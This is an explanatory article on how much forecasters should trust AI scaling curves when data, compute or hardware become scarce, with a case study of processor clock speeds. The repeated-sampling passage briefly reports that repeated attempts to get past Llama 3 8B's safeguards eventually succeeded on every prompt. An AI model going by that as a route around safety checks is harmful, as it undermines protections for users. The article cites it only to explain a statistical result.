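# How much weight to give AI scaling curves when an input runs short

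## What a scaling curve is and what it means to give it weight

A scaling curve is a fitted relation between an AI model's performance and the inputs used to make or run it, for a fixed method. The best-known curves describe large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, and relate a model's prediction error to its size, the amount of text it trains on and the computing power used in training. Developers use these curves to plan expensive training runs, and forecasters use them to guess what later systems will be able to do. In doing so, forecasters assume that the inputs will keep growing. They disagree about how far to trust the old curve when an input becomes scarce.

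### Loss and the inputs that lower it

A language model works through text one token at a time. A token is a word or a piece of a word; three English words make about four tokens on average, according to Our World in Data's *Scaling up* (2025). At each position, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token. The loss is the average of the negative natural logarithms of the probabilities it gave to the tokens that actually came next, so it is higher when those probabilities are lower. Raschka (2026) explains the calculation with the sentence "I really like chocolate" in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*.

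Suppose the model assigned probabilities of 0.5 to "really", 0.25 to "like" and 0.1 to "chocolate". The negative natural logarithms are 0.69, 1.39 and 2.30, and their average, 1.46, is the loss, also called cross-entropy or log-perplexity. Raising e to the power 1.46 gives the perplexity, about 4.3, which means the model's predictions were as uncertain as a choice among 4.3 equally likely tokens each time. A lower loss is better, and even small differences matter. A fall of 0.1 raises the probability of the right token by about a tenth on average, which makes a passage of a thousand tokens more than 10^43 times as probable.

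In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), proposed loss as a common measure for AI developers. Pachocki regards the training of better predictors as the process that most other AI methods only make use of. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz (2026) objected that loss figures are comparable only on the same text, cut into tokens in the same way, and that loss covers only pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict the next token of a very large body of text.

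The loss falls as three quantities grow. Parameters (N) are the numbers inside the model that training adjusts. Training data (D) is the number of tokens the model trains on. Training compute (C) is the total number of arithmetic operations, or FLOP. For the standard kind of language model, C is roughly 6 × N × D, so a model with 70 billion parameters trained on 1.4 trillion tokens needs about 6 × 10^23 operations. Our World in Data estimated that since 2010 parameters had doubled every year, the text that language models train on had tripled every year, and compute had doubled about every six months.

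### The power law

Kaplan and colleagues, in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), found that loss falls as a power of each input, provided that the other inputs are not limiting it. Doubling the number of parameters multiplied the loss by 0.95. Each doubling of a given input therefore cuts the loss by the same percentage, and the relation is a straight line when both axes are logarithmic. Weng (2026) introduces the subject this way in *Scaling Laws, Carefully*. The returns diminish steeply. At 5 per cent a doubling, halving the loss takes more than thirteen doublings of the parameters, which makes the model roughly ten thousand times as large.

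A more general version adds a floor:

L(C) = L∞ + A × C^(−α)

Here L∞ is the floor, the loss that remains however large the input grows, A sets the scale, and α sets how quickly the rest of the loss shrinks. In the textbook treatment in *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), C can be model size, data or compute. The straight line appears only after subtracting L∞ from the loss. A plot of the raw loss flattens near the floor even when the law holds exactly, so flattening is weak evidence that anything has gone wrong. The same treatment calls the law a local empirical model because different experimental regimes can have different slopes.

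Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 models and fitted a formula with two inputs:

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

E is the irreducible loss, the error of an ideal predictor. It should equal the entropy of natural text, the part of what people write that nobody could guess from the preceding words. A/N^α is the extra loss from having a finite model, since N parameters cannot capture every pattern even after perfect training. B/D^β is the extra loss from finite training, since the model sees only a sample of text and takes a limited number of steps. The experimenters cannot observe E directly, so they estimate it from their training runs, along with the other four constants.

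The formula also gives the best way to divide a compute budget. Since C is about 6ND, a larger model must be trained on less text for the same compute, and loss is lowest where neither penalty dominates. Gopher (2021) had 280 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens. Hoffmann and colleagues used the same compute to train Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens, and it beat Gopher on a large range of tests. The usual rule of thumb since then has been about 20 tokens per parameter. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) stresses that this rule is optimal only for minimising training loss at a fixed budget, and that developers who want a small model that is cheap to run use far more tokens per parameter. A curve of loss against compute therefore depends on an assumption about how developers divide the compute between model size and training text.

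A second assumption, that all the training text is fresh, matters more once data is scarce. Hoffmann and colleagues trained on fewer tokens than their corpus contained, so D in their formula means fresh text. Vegesna, Baron and colleagues (2026), in *Quadrillion-parameter transformers and how to train them*, studied models trained on the same text several times and added a term for overfitting, the harm that comes from learning a particular dataset too closely. Using the two-input formula after the fresh text runs out means applying it outside the conditions under which Hoffmann and colleagues fitted it.

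### Three curves that forecasters run together

Strictly speaking, a scaling curve plots loss against inputs. A plot of loss against calendar date is a trend line, which combines the scaling curve with growth in the inputs and any change of method. A plot of capability against calendar date is even less direct, because it also depends on how prediction error translates into useful work and on what developers do to a model after pretraining. Two common measures of capability are the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which the research organisation Epoch AI builds by merging many benchmarks, and the time horizon, which comes from METR, a group that evaluates AI systems. The time horizon is the length of task, measured in human working time, that a model completes with a 50% success rate.

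The relationship between loss and inputs can hold exactly while the curve of loss over time flattens. In an invented example, E is 1.5, the two penalties start at 0.2 each, and a tenfold increase in either input halves its penalty. Developers multiply both inputs by ten every two years. In the right-hand column, the fresh text runs out after year 2 and only the models keep growing.

| Year | Loss if both inputs keep growing | Loss if data stops growing after year 2 |
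|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.900 | 1.900 |
| 2 | 1.700 | 1.700 |
| 4 | 1.600 | 1.650 |
| 6 | 1.550 | 1.625 |

Both columns use the same formula and constants. When both inputs grow, the loss in excess of 1.5 halves every two years. When data stops growing, that excess shrinks by a quarter, then by a sixth, and can never fall below 0.1 however large the models become. A forecast that extended the early halving would have been wrong by year 4, even though every loss still fits the curve when checked against the inputs actually used.

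Real data are harder to read because developers seldom publish their inputs. In November 2026, OpenAI released the loss of 13 of its models. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) fitted these losses against release date and found that loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards. Raschka wished for the same plot with training compute on the horizontal axis. Answering the question requires that plot, because release dates alone cannot show whether the faster fall came from faster-growing inputs or a better method. Capability also need not follow loss. Mowshowitz pointed out that OpenAI's loss barely moved between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, and credited the company's progress in those years almost entirely to later stages of training and to models that reason at length.

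### What it means for an input to run short

The simplest case is a fixed stock that developers use up, such as the good text people have written. In January 2025, Our World in Data reported that the largest public datasets were about ten times bigger than what most models used, and that some researchers expected useful material to run out within a few decades. Vegesna and colleagues assume that compute is growing much faster than the supply of high-quality text. A fixed stock is useful to forecasters because they can estimate its size and roughly when it will run out.

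Compute has no such stock, but its cost can become prohibitive. Epoch AI's *Projecting compute trends* compares the six-month doubling of training compute with an older doubling time of about 20 months, close to Moore's law, the long-running trend in the density of computer chips. It argues that spending cannot outgrow the economy for many years, so the fast trend has to slow eventually. At one doubling every six months, training compute doubles twenty times in ten years. If computing per dollar doubles every two and a half years, cheaper hardware supplies four of those doublings, and bigger budgets would have to supply the other sixteen. A training run that cost $100 million at the start would cost about $6.5 trillion at the end. Rising cost usually slows an input's growth gradually rather than stopping it on a particular day, and a fall in prices or a burst of investment can delay the slowdown.

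Physical limits are the third possibility. No transistor can be smaller than an atom, and a data centre takes time to build whatever the budget. Construction delays can slow scaling well before it reaches any hard limit. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* estimates that every tenfold increase in compute adds about a year between the start of a project and its use. On the existing trend, OpenAI would have had a trillion-dollar cluster around 2030, but the longer lead times move that to around 2035.

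Whichever way an input runs short, developers can try to use their compute elsewhere. Besides pretraining, they can use it for reinforcement learning (RL), in which the model attempts tasks, such as mathematics problems with checkable answers, and training rewards it for success. They can also use it for inference, which means running the finished model, for instance on long chains of reasoning or repeated attempts at one problem. The formula for L(N, D) has no term for RL or inference, so moving compute into either can raise capability without changing the predicted loss. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* reports that heavier use of RL, more inference-time compute and written-out reasoning all arrived within the same few months, around the time that capabilities sped up, which makes it hard to credit any one of them. A renewal occurs when a new input or method brings progress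 back to its old pace or a faster one. A break is a lasting change in a curve's slope or level that its earlier points did not predict.

### Putting a number on trust

The curve's forecasting weight, w, is the chance that the old curve still holds t years from now. The forecast gives a share w to what the curve implies and 1 − w to a wider distribution that includes outcomes both better and worse than the curve. Suppose the curve, if it holds, implies a 90 per cent chance that some capability arrives within five years, and the wider distribution implies 40 per cent. If w is 0.6, the combined forecast is 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.4, or 70 per cent. If w is 0.2, it is 50 per cent.

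The simplest model of w treats breaks as accidents that happen at a steady rate. If a curve has the same small chance of breaking in every short stretch of time, adding up to a rate of r per year, its chance of lasting t years is

w = exp(−rt)

At r = 0.1, which means one break a decade on average, w is 0.90 after one year, 0.61 after five and 0.37 after ten. At r = 0.3, w is 0.74, 0.22 and 0.05 after the same periods. The same evidence can therefore justify giving a curve heavy weight in a forecast for next year and very little in a forecast for the next decade. The value of r has to come from the record of past breaks.

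The weak point of this model is its assumption that breaks occur at a steady rate. If the stock of text will run out at a roughly known date, a curve that depends on text should become more likely to break as that date approaches. The model also counts only the first break. After a renewal, progress may return to near the old line, in which case w understates the chance that the line gives the right answer. And r differs from curve to curve. In the table above, loss against date broke, but loss against inputs did not.

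Uncertainty about r also changes the shape of w. If a forecaster starts by treating every rate as equally likely and then sees a trend survive for T years, they should put its chance of surviving t more years at T/(T + t). This is a form of Lindy's law, the rule of thumb that a trend will probably last about as long again as it already has. For a seven-year-old trend, the formula gives 0.58 at five years and 0.41 at ten, close to the steady model with r = 0.1. At twenty years it gives 0.26, while the steady model gives 0.14.

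### Two opposed intuitions

Many people already feel strongly about whether a scaling curve will continue. Some say that it always has, and that developers found another way each time sceptics announced its end. They put the burden of proof on anyone who says this shortage is different. Others say that all exponentials become sigmoids, S-shaped curves that begin as exponentials and then flatten, as the total number of cases in an epidemic does. Scott Alexander, in Astral Codex Ten's *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*, grants that this slogan is technically true but finds it an annoying talking point. We can't tell from the slogan or the early data when a curve will flatten. A standard S-curve that has reached 5 per cent of its ceiling is only 5 per cent below the exponential it started as, and noisy measurements easily hide that gap.

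In the discussion under *All exponentials are eventually s curves*, one participant reasonably replies that a model with the bend in it is arguably better, because everyone knows the bend will come. Another answers that a forecaster may leave it out after saying openly that the midpoint and the ceiling are too far off to matter for the purpose at hand. The disagreement is then about the forecast's horizon rather than the curve's shape, and w and t belong in that discussion.

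Loss falls as a power law in the inputs, with diminishing returns from the start. The exponential growth is in the inputs, above all compute, and the slogan about sigmoids is most defensible when applied to them. Whether capability growth must slow when growth in an input slows depends on how much RL, inference-time compute or some newer method can compensate.

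## What theory says about when the curves should hold

A fitted power law does not show how far it extends. To judge that, a forecaster needs an explanation of why loss follows a power law, because the explanation will depend on certain conditions, and a shortage may remove one of them. Researchers have proposed several explanations for pretraining. These are based on different assumptions about what a network learns, but in most of them the slope of the curve depends on the data.

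### Cutting up a surface

Sharma and Kaplan (2020), in *A Neural Scaling Law from the Dimension of the Data Manifold*, treat learning as approximating a smooth function. Raw text and images have very many dimensions, but a network needs a smaller number of features, d, to make its predictions. The data then lie on a surface, or manifold, with intrinsic dimension d.

Suppose the network divides the manifold into cells of side s and fits a simple function inside each. Covering the manifold takes about s^(−d) cells, so a network with N parameters can afford cells of side N^(−1/d). If it fits a constant in each cell, its error is proportional to s and its squared error to s². Networks built from ReLUs, a common kind of unit, fit sloping pieces instead. Those leave an error proportional to s² and a loss proportional to s⁴, which gives

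L(N) − L∞ ∝ N^(−4/d)

Halving the side length of each cell takes 2^d times as many parameters. At d = 50 that is a factor of about 10^15, which would explain why the curve is so shallow and why it stays smooth over so many orders of magnitude.

Sharma and Kaplan tested this by training small networks to imitate random ones whose number of inputs they controlled, and the measured dimension matched 4/α almost exactly. The match was worse for language models, whose exponent α of 0.076 implies a dimension of about 53, while the measured dimension was at least 90. This doesn't contradict the theory, which only requires α to be at least about 4 divided by the dimension, but a bound that loose is of little use for forecasting.

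Loss stops following a power law in model size N when the model starts to overfit a finite dataset, or when the only loss left comes from noise in the data. Sharma and Kaplan also suggest that the data manifold may be thin in some directions, like a pancake, and that only very large models would begin to resolve its thickness. The slope would then change at a size that couldn't be predicted from smaller models.

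### When one input stands still

In *Explaining Neural Scaling Laws*, Bahri, Dyer and colleagues (2021) studied how loss changes when one input grows and the other stays fixed. While the fixed input is plentiful enough to hardly matter, loss falls as a power of the growing input. The exponent depends on the data and is usually between 0 and 1, as in the argument about cells. They call this resolution-limited scaling.

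Once the fixed input becomes the bottleneck, the loss approaches a floor, and the gap above the floor shrinks as 1/x, where x is the input still growing, either dataset size or network width. For example, as a network trained on a given dataset gets wider, its predictions approach a definite limit, and the fluctuations around that limit change the loss by an amount proportional to 1/width. This variance-limited exponent of 1 is the same for every dataset and architecture. In an ordinary deep network, the parameter count grows as the square of the width, so multiplying the parameters by ten cuts the gap to about a third.

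If text runs out, then, larger models should still lower the loss for a while before stalling at a level set by the dataset. The formula of Hoffmann and colleagues has a similar floor, E + B/D^β, but its exponent for model size never changes, so it may mispredict how fast the loss approaches that floor. *Scaling and renormalization in high-dimensional regression* (2024) found that, in linear models, the exponent for the bottleneck input always depends on the data, while the exponent for the other input is 1. The slope in data is therefore the one worth knowing when text is short. *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024) treated the case where one input is capped as having limited relevance, because developers were still increasing both, but it made an exception for a shortage of data.

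Bahri and colleagues also altered the data directly. Switching datasets or adding noise changed the exponent strongly, but merging an image classifier's categories into broader ones did not.

### Skills in order of frequency

Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, instead assume that a network learns separate pieces of knowledge or skill, which they call quanta. Each skill helps with some fraction of predictions, and the network learns the most useful skills first. If the k-th skill is needed with a frequency proportional to k^(−(α+1)), a model that has learned the first n skills still has higher loss on predictions that need the rest, and the combined frequency of those remaining skills is proportional to n^(−α). Each newly learned skill lowers the loss in a small jump, and the smooth curve is an average over many such jumps.

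The exponents depend on what limits n. If every skill takes up the same number of parameters, n is proportional to N and the exponent for model size is α. If the model must see some minimum number of examples of a skill before learning it, the rarest skill it can learn is the one that just reaches that number, so n grows as D^(1/(α+1)) and the exponent for data is α/(α+1). With the data capped, the model eventually learns every skill that has enough examples in the data, and further parameters add nothing. The plateau is again at a definite level, but the idealised model reaches it abruptly, whereas Bahri and colleagues expect a gradual approach.

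On an artificial dataset of 500 subtasks with chosen frequencies, networks learned each subtask suddenly and the total loss followed the predicted lines. Real language fit the theory less neatly. Across the first six models in Pythia, an open family of language models of increasing size, loss fell with an exponent of about 0.083, but the seventh and largest did not follow the curve, and Michaud and colleagues left it out of the fit. On most tokens the loss improved at several sizes rather than in one jump, so a typical prediction must draw on several skills. *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) found that the theory predicts the exponent for parameters well but usually underestimates the one for training steps. Frequency may not determine the order in which skills are learned, either. *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units* (2026) lists rival explanations, including that some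 skills can only be learned after their prerequisites.

### Deriving the slope from the text

The newest and most exact account, *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language* (Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues, 2026), predicts the exponent for data from two measurements, with no adjustable constants.

The first is how fast the correlation between two tokens fades as the distance n between them grows. They find that it falls roughly as n^(−β). A sample of P tokens contains random noise of size about 1/√P, so a model can detect correlations only out to the distance where n^(−β) equals the noise, which is P^(1/(2β)). More data lets the model use words further back. The second measurement is how much those extra words help. The uncertainty about the next token, given the previous n, falls towards its limit as n^(−γ). Putting the two together gives

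L(P) − L∞ ∝ P^(−γ/(2β))

For TinyStories, a collection of simple machine-written stories, γ is 0.325 and β is 0.88, so the predicted exponent is 0.185. For a set of Wikipedia articles, the predicted exponent is 0.141. Doubling the data should remove about 12 per cent of the excess loss on the stories and about 9 per cent on Wikipedia. The slopes measured for models trained from scratch agreed with both predictions within error over most of the range tested.

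The derivation assumes that a model quickly learns to use whatever context its data makes usable. Cagnetta and colleagues tested this assumption and found that it held in their models. A cap on context length produces its own plateau, because more data can't extend the usable distance beyond the longest passage the model can take in. In Wikipedia text, the correlations fade at one rate up to about 32 tokens and at a different rate beyond that. If the theory is right, the loss curve should change slope when models have enough data to use context beyond that distance, and a forecaster could predict the change from the text alone.

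The tests were small and used models with only a few tens of tokens of context, while frontier models train on trillions of tokens and take in more than 100,000 at once. The measurement of γ also relied on trained language models because direct counting is infeasible, although different architectures gave the same value.

### What new data can change

If the data determines the slope, adding a different kind of text changes the curve. Forecasts from the old constants may then be too pessimistic, or too optimistic if the new text is noisy or repetitive. If the kind of text stays the same but one input is capped, the curve should flatten at a level that a forecaster can calculate in advance from the fitted constants.

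The curves probably depend on more than the data. Cagnetta and colleagues cite *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026), in which power laws appeared even for artificial data with no explicit power-law structure, such as random walks on graphs. In *Neural Scaling Laws Trilogy*, Liu derives part of the loss from the architecture. A model must pack more features into its internal representation than the representation has dimensions, and the resulting interference adds a loss proportional to 1/width. A new architecture could therefore shift the curve even if the data stayed the same.

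### Reinforcement learning and repeated attempts

None of these accounts covers reinforcement learning (RL). They concern error on a fixed dataset, while a model in RL generates its own training data, which changes as the model changes. People also design RL rewards ad hoc, whereas cross-entropy, the measure used in pretraining, is grounded in information theory. *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws* (2026) gives both differences as reasons to doubt that pretraining scaling laws carry over to RL.

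*How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) presents a separate theory, in which a system first picks a reasoning strategy from a fixed library and then carries it out. RL moves probability towards the strategies that earn reward on the training problems. In the limit, only the best-supported strategies remain, in the same relative proportions as before RL. Performance rises on tasks that need those strategies and falls on tasks that need the others. Because the library is fixed, gains from better selection must level off.

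Cheng and colleagues use these dynamics to derive two curves that other researchers had already been fitting to RL. One is a straight line in the logarithm of compute, and the other is an S-curve in the same variable, called a log-sigmoid. They justify both only as local approximations. When they predicted later training from early training, the accuracy varied with the mix of training problems and the subject of the test. This is weak support for extending an RL curve by several orders of magnitude.

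Repeated sampling, the simplest use of inference-time compute, has a much better theory. If a model solves a problem with probability p on each attempt, it fails all k independent attempts with probability (1 − p)^k, which shrinks exponentially in k. But the average failure rate across a benchmark often shrinks only as a power law, k^(−b). In *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) proved that this happens when the density of very hard problems, those with p near 0, is proportional to p^(b−1). They also proved that, under mild conditions, the power law appears only when the benchmark has this tail of hard problems.

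If success rates are spread uniformly from 0 to 1 across problems, the average failure rate after k attempts is 1/(k + 1), or 9 per cent after ten attempts, whereas a single problem with even odds remains unsolved after ten attempts only 0.1 per cent of the time. The exponent therefore comes from the distribution of difficulty, and if some problems have no chance of being solved, the average failure rate levels off above zero. Schaeffer and colleagues could also explain an exception. Attackers who tried repeatedly to get past the safeguards of Llama 3 8B succeeded on every prompt within their budget. Failures fell faster than a power law because there was no tail of nearly impossible prompts.

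The result applies to independent attempts when something can recognise a correct answer, but not to one long chain of reasoning. *A Survey of Test-Time Compute* (2025) found no universal law, partly because the methods work in different ways, and *From Approximation to Emergence* recommends a separate exponent for each combination of task, answer-checker and inference method. Further training can also change the exponent. *Learning Shrinks the Hard Tail* (2026) derives this in a simplified linear model, in which training leaves fewer of the hard problems that determine how much repeated attempts help.

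### Curves with breaks in them

One response to missing theory is a more flexible curve. Caballero, Gupta and colleagues (2022), in *Broken Neural Scaling Laws*, proposed a chain of power laws with smooth joins. With a single break at x₁ it is

y = a + b × x^(−c₀) × (1 + (x/x₁)^(1/f))^(−c₁f)

Here x is the input, y is the error or score, and a is the limit that y approaches. When x is well below x₁, the last bracket is close to 1, which leaves an ordinary power law with exponent c₀. When x is well above x₁, the exponent is c₀ + c₁. The constant f sets how gradual the change is, and each further break adds another bracket with three more constants.

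Caballero and colleagues fitted a formula to the smaller-scale points of many curves and used it to predict the larger ones. It extrapolated best on 69 per cent of image tasks and 75 per cent of language tasks, while the runners-up were best on 14 and 10 per cent. It also fitted curves for game-playing agents trained by RL, curves against inference compute, and curves where performance gets worse before it gets better. But, as they acknowledge, the formula can fit any smooth curve if it has enough breaks, so we can't infer anything about the mechanism from a good fit.

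The flexibility also doesn't help with a sharp break that lies ahead. Suppose c₁ = 1 and the measurement is taken halfway to the break, at x = x₁/2. With a gradual break (f = 1), the reducible error is already a third below the old power law, and the bend is easy to see. With a sharp one (f = 0.1), the difference is only about 0.01 per cent. Ordinary variation between training runs would hide that, and a curve with no break would fit just as well.

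Caballero and colleagues had trouble predicting past a break in the scaling curve of a small model learning four-digit addition. The model's error began to fall much faster at around 415 training examples, and they could predict the rest of the curve only after including runs with at least 720. Even in a simulation with no noise, they needed points up to about 415. *Bayesian Neural Scaling Law Extrapolation with Prior-Data Fitted Networks* (2025) replaces the single best curve with a range of possible ones, which better represents the uncertainty. But when the data show no sign of a break, the probability of one has to come from the prior, meaning from how often other curves have broken.

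A data shortage is a partial exception. Losses measured while data is plentiful show no sign of the later plateau, but because the stock of text is fixed, a forecaster can estimate roughly when the plateau will arrive. Nobody can make such an estimate for the pancake-shaped manifold or for a method not yet invented.

### Forecasting after the world has moved

Economists have studied this problem for longer. In *An Overview of Forecasting Facing Breaks*, Castle, Clements and Hendry (2016) argue that a wrong model seldom makes forecasts fail by itself. If the world stays the same, a model that omits relevant variables still forecasts about as well as it fitted the past, because the omissions average out. Forecasts fail because of location shifts, which are changes in the long-run mean. After a shift, every forecast misses in the same direction until somebody re-estimates the mean, even if the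 model was exactly right before. Changes in the other coefficients that leave the mean unchanged make forecasts noisier but don't bias them.

For a trend line, the relevant mean is the average change per year. In Cotra, Denain and Cunningham's fit to the losses of 13 OpenAI models, loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that. A forecaster who kept the old average would have predicted losses that were too high by 0.134 for every year the new pace lasted. The quickest remedy is to extend the latest change instead of the long-run average. This removes most of the bias soon after a shift, but it also puts all the noise of the latest observations into the forecast. Castle and colleagues compare such methods to insurance.

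Pesaran and Timmermann (2006), in *Selection of Estimation Window in the Presence of Breaks*, worked out how much old data to keep. For a series that varies around a mean, suppose the forecaster averages v₁ observations from before the break and v₂ from after it, v in all. If the noise has standard deviation σ and the mean moved by λσ, the expected squared error of the next forecast is

σ² × [1 + λ²(v₁/v)² + 1/v]

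The 1 is the unavoidable noise in the next observation. The second term is the squared bias from the old data, and the third is the error from averaging a limited number of observations.

In an invented example, a capability index rose by an average of 3 points a quarter for 16 quarters, then changed pace 4 quarters ago. Quarterly noise has a standard deviation of 1 point. The table gives the last two terms, the squared error from misjudging the pace.

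| Quarters averaged | New pace 3.5 | New pace 4 | New pace 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latest 4 (all new) | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Latest 5 | 0.21 | 0.24 | 0.36 |
| Latest 8 | 0.19 | 0.38 | 1.13 |
| All 20 | 0.21 | 0.69 | 2.61 |

Even the full history beats the four clean observations after a small change, but it is ten times worse after a large one. Minimising the formula gives the best share of old observations to include in the window as 1/(2v₂λ²), or the whole history if that exceeds 1. This share falls as new observations come in, and it is much smaller for larger breaks.

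The error from this bias grows with the forecast horizon. If the new pace is 5 points per quarter, the 20-quarter average is 3.4, so a three-year forecast based on that average gives a gain of 41 points, compared with 60 at the new pace. The calculation also assumes that no further break occurs in those three years.

In practice the forecaster doesn't know v₂ and λ. Pesaran and Timmermann simulated several kinds of break 5,000 times each and found that the best method depended on the break's timing, size and nature. Calculating the trade-off explicitly usually did slightly worse than discarding everything before the estimated break, because the estimates of the break's date and size were so poor. For some small breaks, averaging the forecasts from many different windows worked better than trying to date the break. Frontier AI models are few and the measurements are noisy, so a forecaster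 may have to use a mixture of old and new data for some time.

### How much a mechanism adds

It seems natural to trust a curve more when someone can explain it. The explanation shows what has to stay the same for the curve to hold, such as the mixture of text, and a forecaster can check whether it has. A forecaster can also use it to predict when the curve will reach a plateau that curve-fitting would not reveal.

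The objection is that the explanations came after the curves. Sharma and Kaplan already had the exponent for language when they proposed their theory. Since then, theories as different as cells on a manifold and skills in a queue have each produced a power law, so observing a power law is poor evidence for any one of them. Sharma and Kaplan warned that their theory would be tautological on real data without an independent measurement of the manifold's dimension, d. *Foundation Models for Discovery and Exploration in Chemical Space* (2025) reasons backwards from a fitted data exponent of 0.54 to infer a manifold of at least about 7.4 dimensions. In *EdgeBench* (2026), a study of how AI systems improve by learning from real-world environments, the researchers chose the log-sigmoid because it matched their idea of the mechanism, but several other S-curves fitted almost equally well, so the data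 hardly favored that mechanism over its rivals. *Beyond Scaling Curves* (2025) still considered it unclear how the theoretical models apply to large language models.

Cagnetta and colleagues partly answer the objection, because they derived their exponents from measured properties of the text and then compared them with trained models. That justifies some extra weight for curves of loss against data, at least for the same kind of text and near the scales they tested. It justifies much less extra weight for a trend line, because a theory of why loss falls with data cannot predict how much developers will spend or when they will find a new method. Economists likewise had detailed structural models in 2008, but almost none of them forecast the financial crisis (Hendry and Mizon 2012).

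## Four technology trends whose inputs ran short

Theory leaves open whether developers will find a replacement when an input runs short. The history of other technologies gives some evidence, since engineers have often used up something a trend depended on. Four well-known cases ended very differently. Processor clock speeds stopped rising and never regained their old pace. Transistor density kept growing because the industry put increasing effort into shrinking transistors. Solar module prices stalled for about four years and then caught up with their old curve. US crude oil output fell for most of four decades before it passed its old record.

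Three of these curves are trend lines plotted against time. The solar curve is closer to a scaling curve because it relates price to the quantity manufacturers have produced.

### Clock speed

A processor's clock speed is the number of cycles it runs each second. Intel's 8088 chip ran at 5 million cycles a second (5 MHz) in 1979, and the company's fastest chip of 2004 ran at 3.8 billion (3.8 GHz). That is a 760-fold rise in 25 years, or about 30 per cent a year. In *Intel cancels top-speed Pentium 4 chip*, Gruener remarked on how consistent the rise had been.

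Much of the growth came from Dennard scaling, named after Robert Dennard of IBM, who described it with colleagues in 1974. Horowitz, Alon and colleagues, in *Scaling, Power, and the Future of CMOS* (2005), explain that smaller transistors are faster and cheaper and use less energy, provided that engineers lower the voltage in step with the dimensions. The power a circuit uses in switching is

P = C × V² × f

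where C is its capacitance (the charge it stores per volt), V the supply voltage and f the clock speed. Suppose engineers divide every dimension and the voltage by κ. Capacitance falls to 1/κ of its old value and the clock can run κ times faster, so each transistor uses 1/κ² as much power. But κ² times as many transistors now fit in the same area, so the chip gives off the same heat per square centimetre. With κ at about 1.4, a typical step from one generation to the next, a chip of the same size has twice the transistors, runs 40 per cent faster and gets no hotter.

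If the voltage stays fixed, the changes in capacitance and frequency cancel out. Each transistor then uses as much power as before, and the heat per square centimetre doubles with every generation.

Chipmakers ran short of room to lower the voltage. A transistor turns on when the voltage at its gate passes a threshold, and a lower supply voltage needs a lower threshold if the transistor is to stay fast. But a little current leaks through even when the transistor is off, and this leakage grows exponentially as the threshold falls. How quickly it grows depends on temperature, which shrinking the transistor doesn't change. Figures from Horowitz and colleagues imply that cutting the threshold by 80 millivolts multiplies the leakage by ten. By the early 2000s, leakage used so much of the power budget that the harm from lowering the threshold further outweighed the benefit. Supply voltage, which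 had tracked feature size since the mid-1990s, almost stopped falling. Shape of Code's *Dennard scaling a necessary condition for Moore's law* (2026) puts the practical limit at about 1 volt. It also describes a second limit, which is that the insulating layer under the gate leaked badly once it was less than seven atoms thick.

Designers had also been raising clock speeds faster than Dennard scaling allowed. The clock doubled with each generation while the transistors became only about 1.4 times faster. Designers got the rest of the speedup by dividing each instruction into shorter steps, so less had to happen in each cycle. Shortening the steps was a second input with its own limit, and it made chips hotter. Power density rose thirtyfold while the industry was roughly following Dennard's rules.

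The industry's associations set out their expectations in the International Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors (ITRS), which looked 15 years ahead. Design & Reuse's *Processor technology pace may slightly accelerate in 2001 technology roadmap* (2001) gives the clock speeds from the 1999 edition, and Kahng (2002) reproduces those from the 2001 edition. The later figures come from the ITRS's *Overall Roadmap Technology Characteristics* (2003) and *Executive Summary* (2005, 2007).

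| Edition | GHz expected in 2005 | In 2007 | In 2010 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1999 | 4.2 | – | – |
| 2001 | 5.2 | 6.7 | 11.5 |
| 2003 | 5.2 | 9.3 | 15.1 |
| 2005 | 5.2 | 9.3 | 15.1 |
| 2007 | – | 4.7 | 5.9 |

The forecasts became more optimistic as the break approached. The chapter *Clocking Multi-GHz Systems*, written for chip designers when the fastest chips ran slightly above 3 GHz, similarly gave 10 GHz as the expected speed within five years.

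The trend in clock speeds changed in 2004. On 7 May, Intel cancelled its next generation of single-core chips and brought forward processors with two cores (two processing units on one piece of silicon) (Burt, 2004, *Intels Dual-Core Chips Bump Next-Gen Pentium 4, Xeon*). In October it dropped the 4 GHz Pentium 4, which left 3.8 GHz as its top speed. An Intel spokesman told The Register (2004) that the change was an "exclamation point" on a shift already under way.

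Intel's explanations varied. The same spokesman denied to IT World Canada that engineering difficulties had caused the May cancellation. R&D World's *Intel Scraps Tejas, Will Focus On Dual-Core Processors* linked it to the power consumption of high-frequency chips. By October, a marketing manager conceded in Tom's Hardware's *Larger cache to keep Pentium 4 competitive until arrival of dual-cores* that Intel could have reached 4 GHz, but that performance and power were no longer rising together in an acceptable way.

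Some observers noticed the slowdown quickly. In early 2005, the programmer Herb Sutter's article *The Free Lunch Is Over* plotted Intel's clock speeds and dated the bend to the start of 2003. The roadmap's working groups took longer. In July 2005, Robert Doering of Texas Instruments, one of the roadmap's leaders, called the coming edition "significantly more aggressive" on several scaling parameters, according to *Chip Industry Entering New Era* (2005). That edition kept the 2003 edition's clock speeds for every year the two tables share. It listed 5.2 GHz for 2005, when Intel's fastest chip had been at 3.8 GHz for a year.

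In 2007 the working groups cut expected growth from 17 per cent a year to 8, citing the recent slowdown and a limit of 200 watts per chip. This lowered their forecast for 2020 from 73 GHz to 12. The ITRS's *Executive Summary* (2011) halved the expected growth rate again, to 4 per cent. The detection lag is the time between a break and the first public, quantified statement that it had happened. Here it was about two years, if the break came in 2003 and Sutter's article counts as such a statement. The working groups took two years longer to correct the official forecast.

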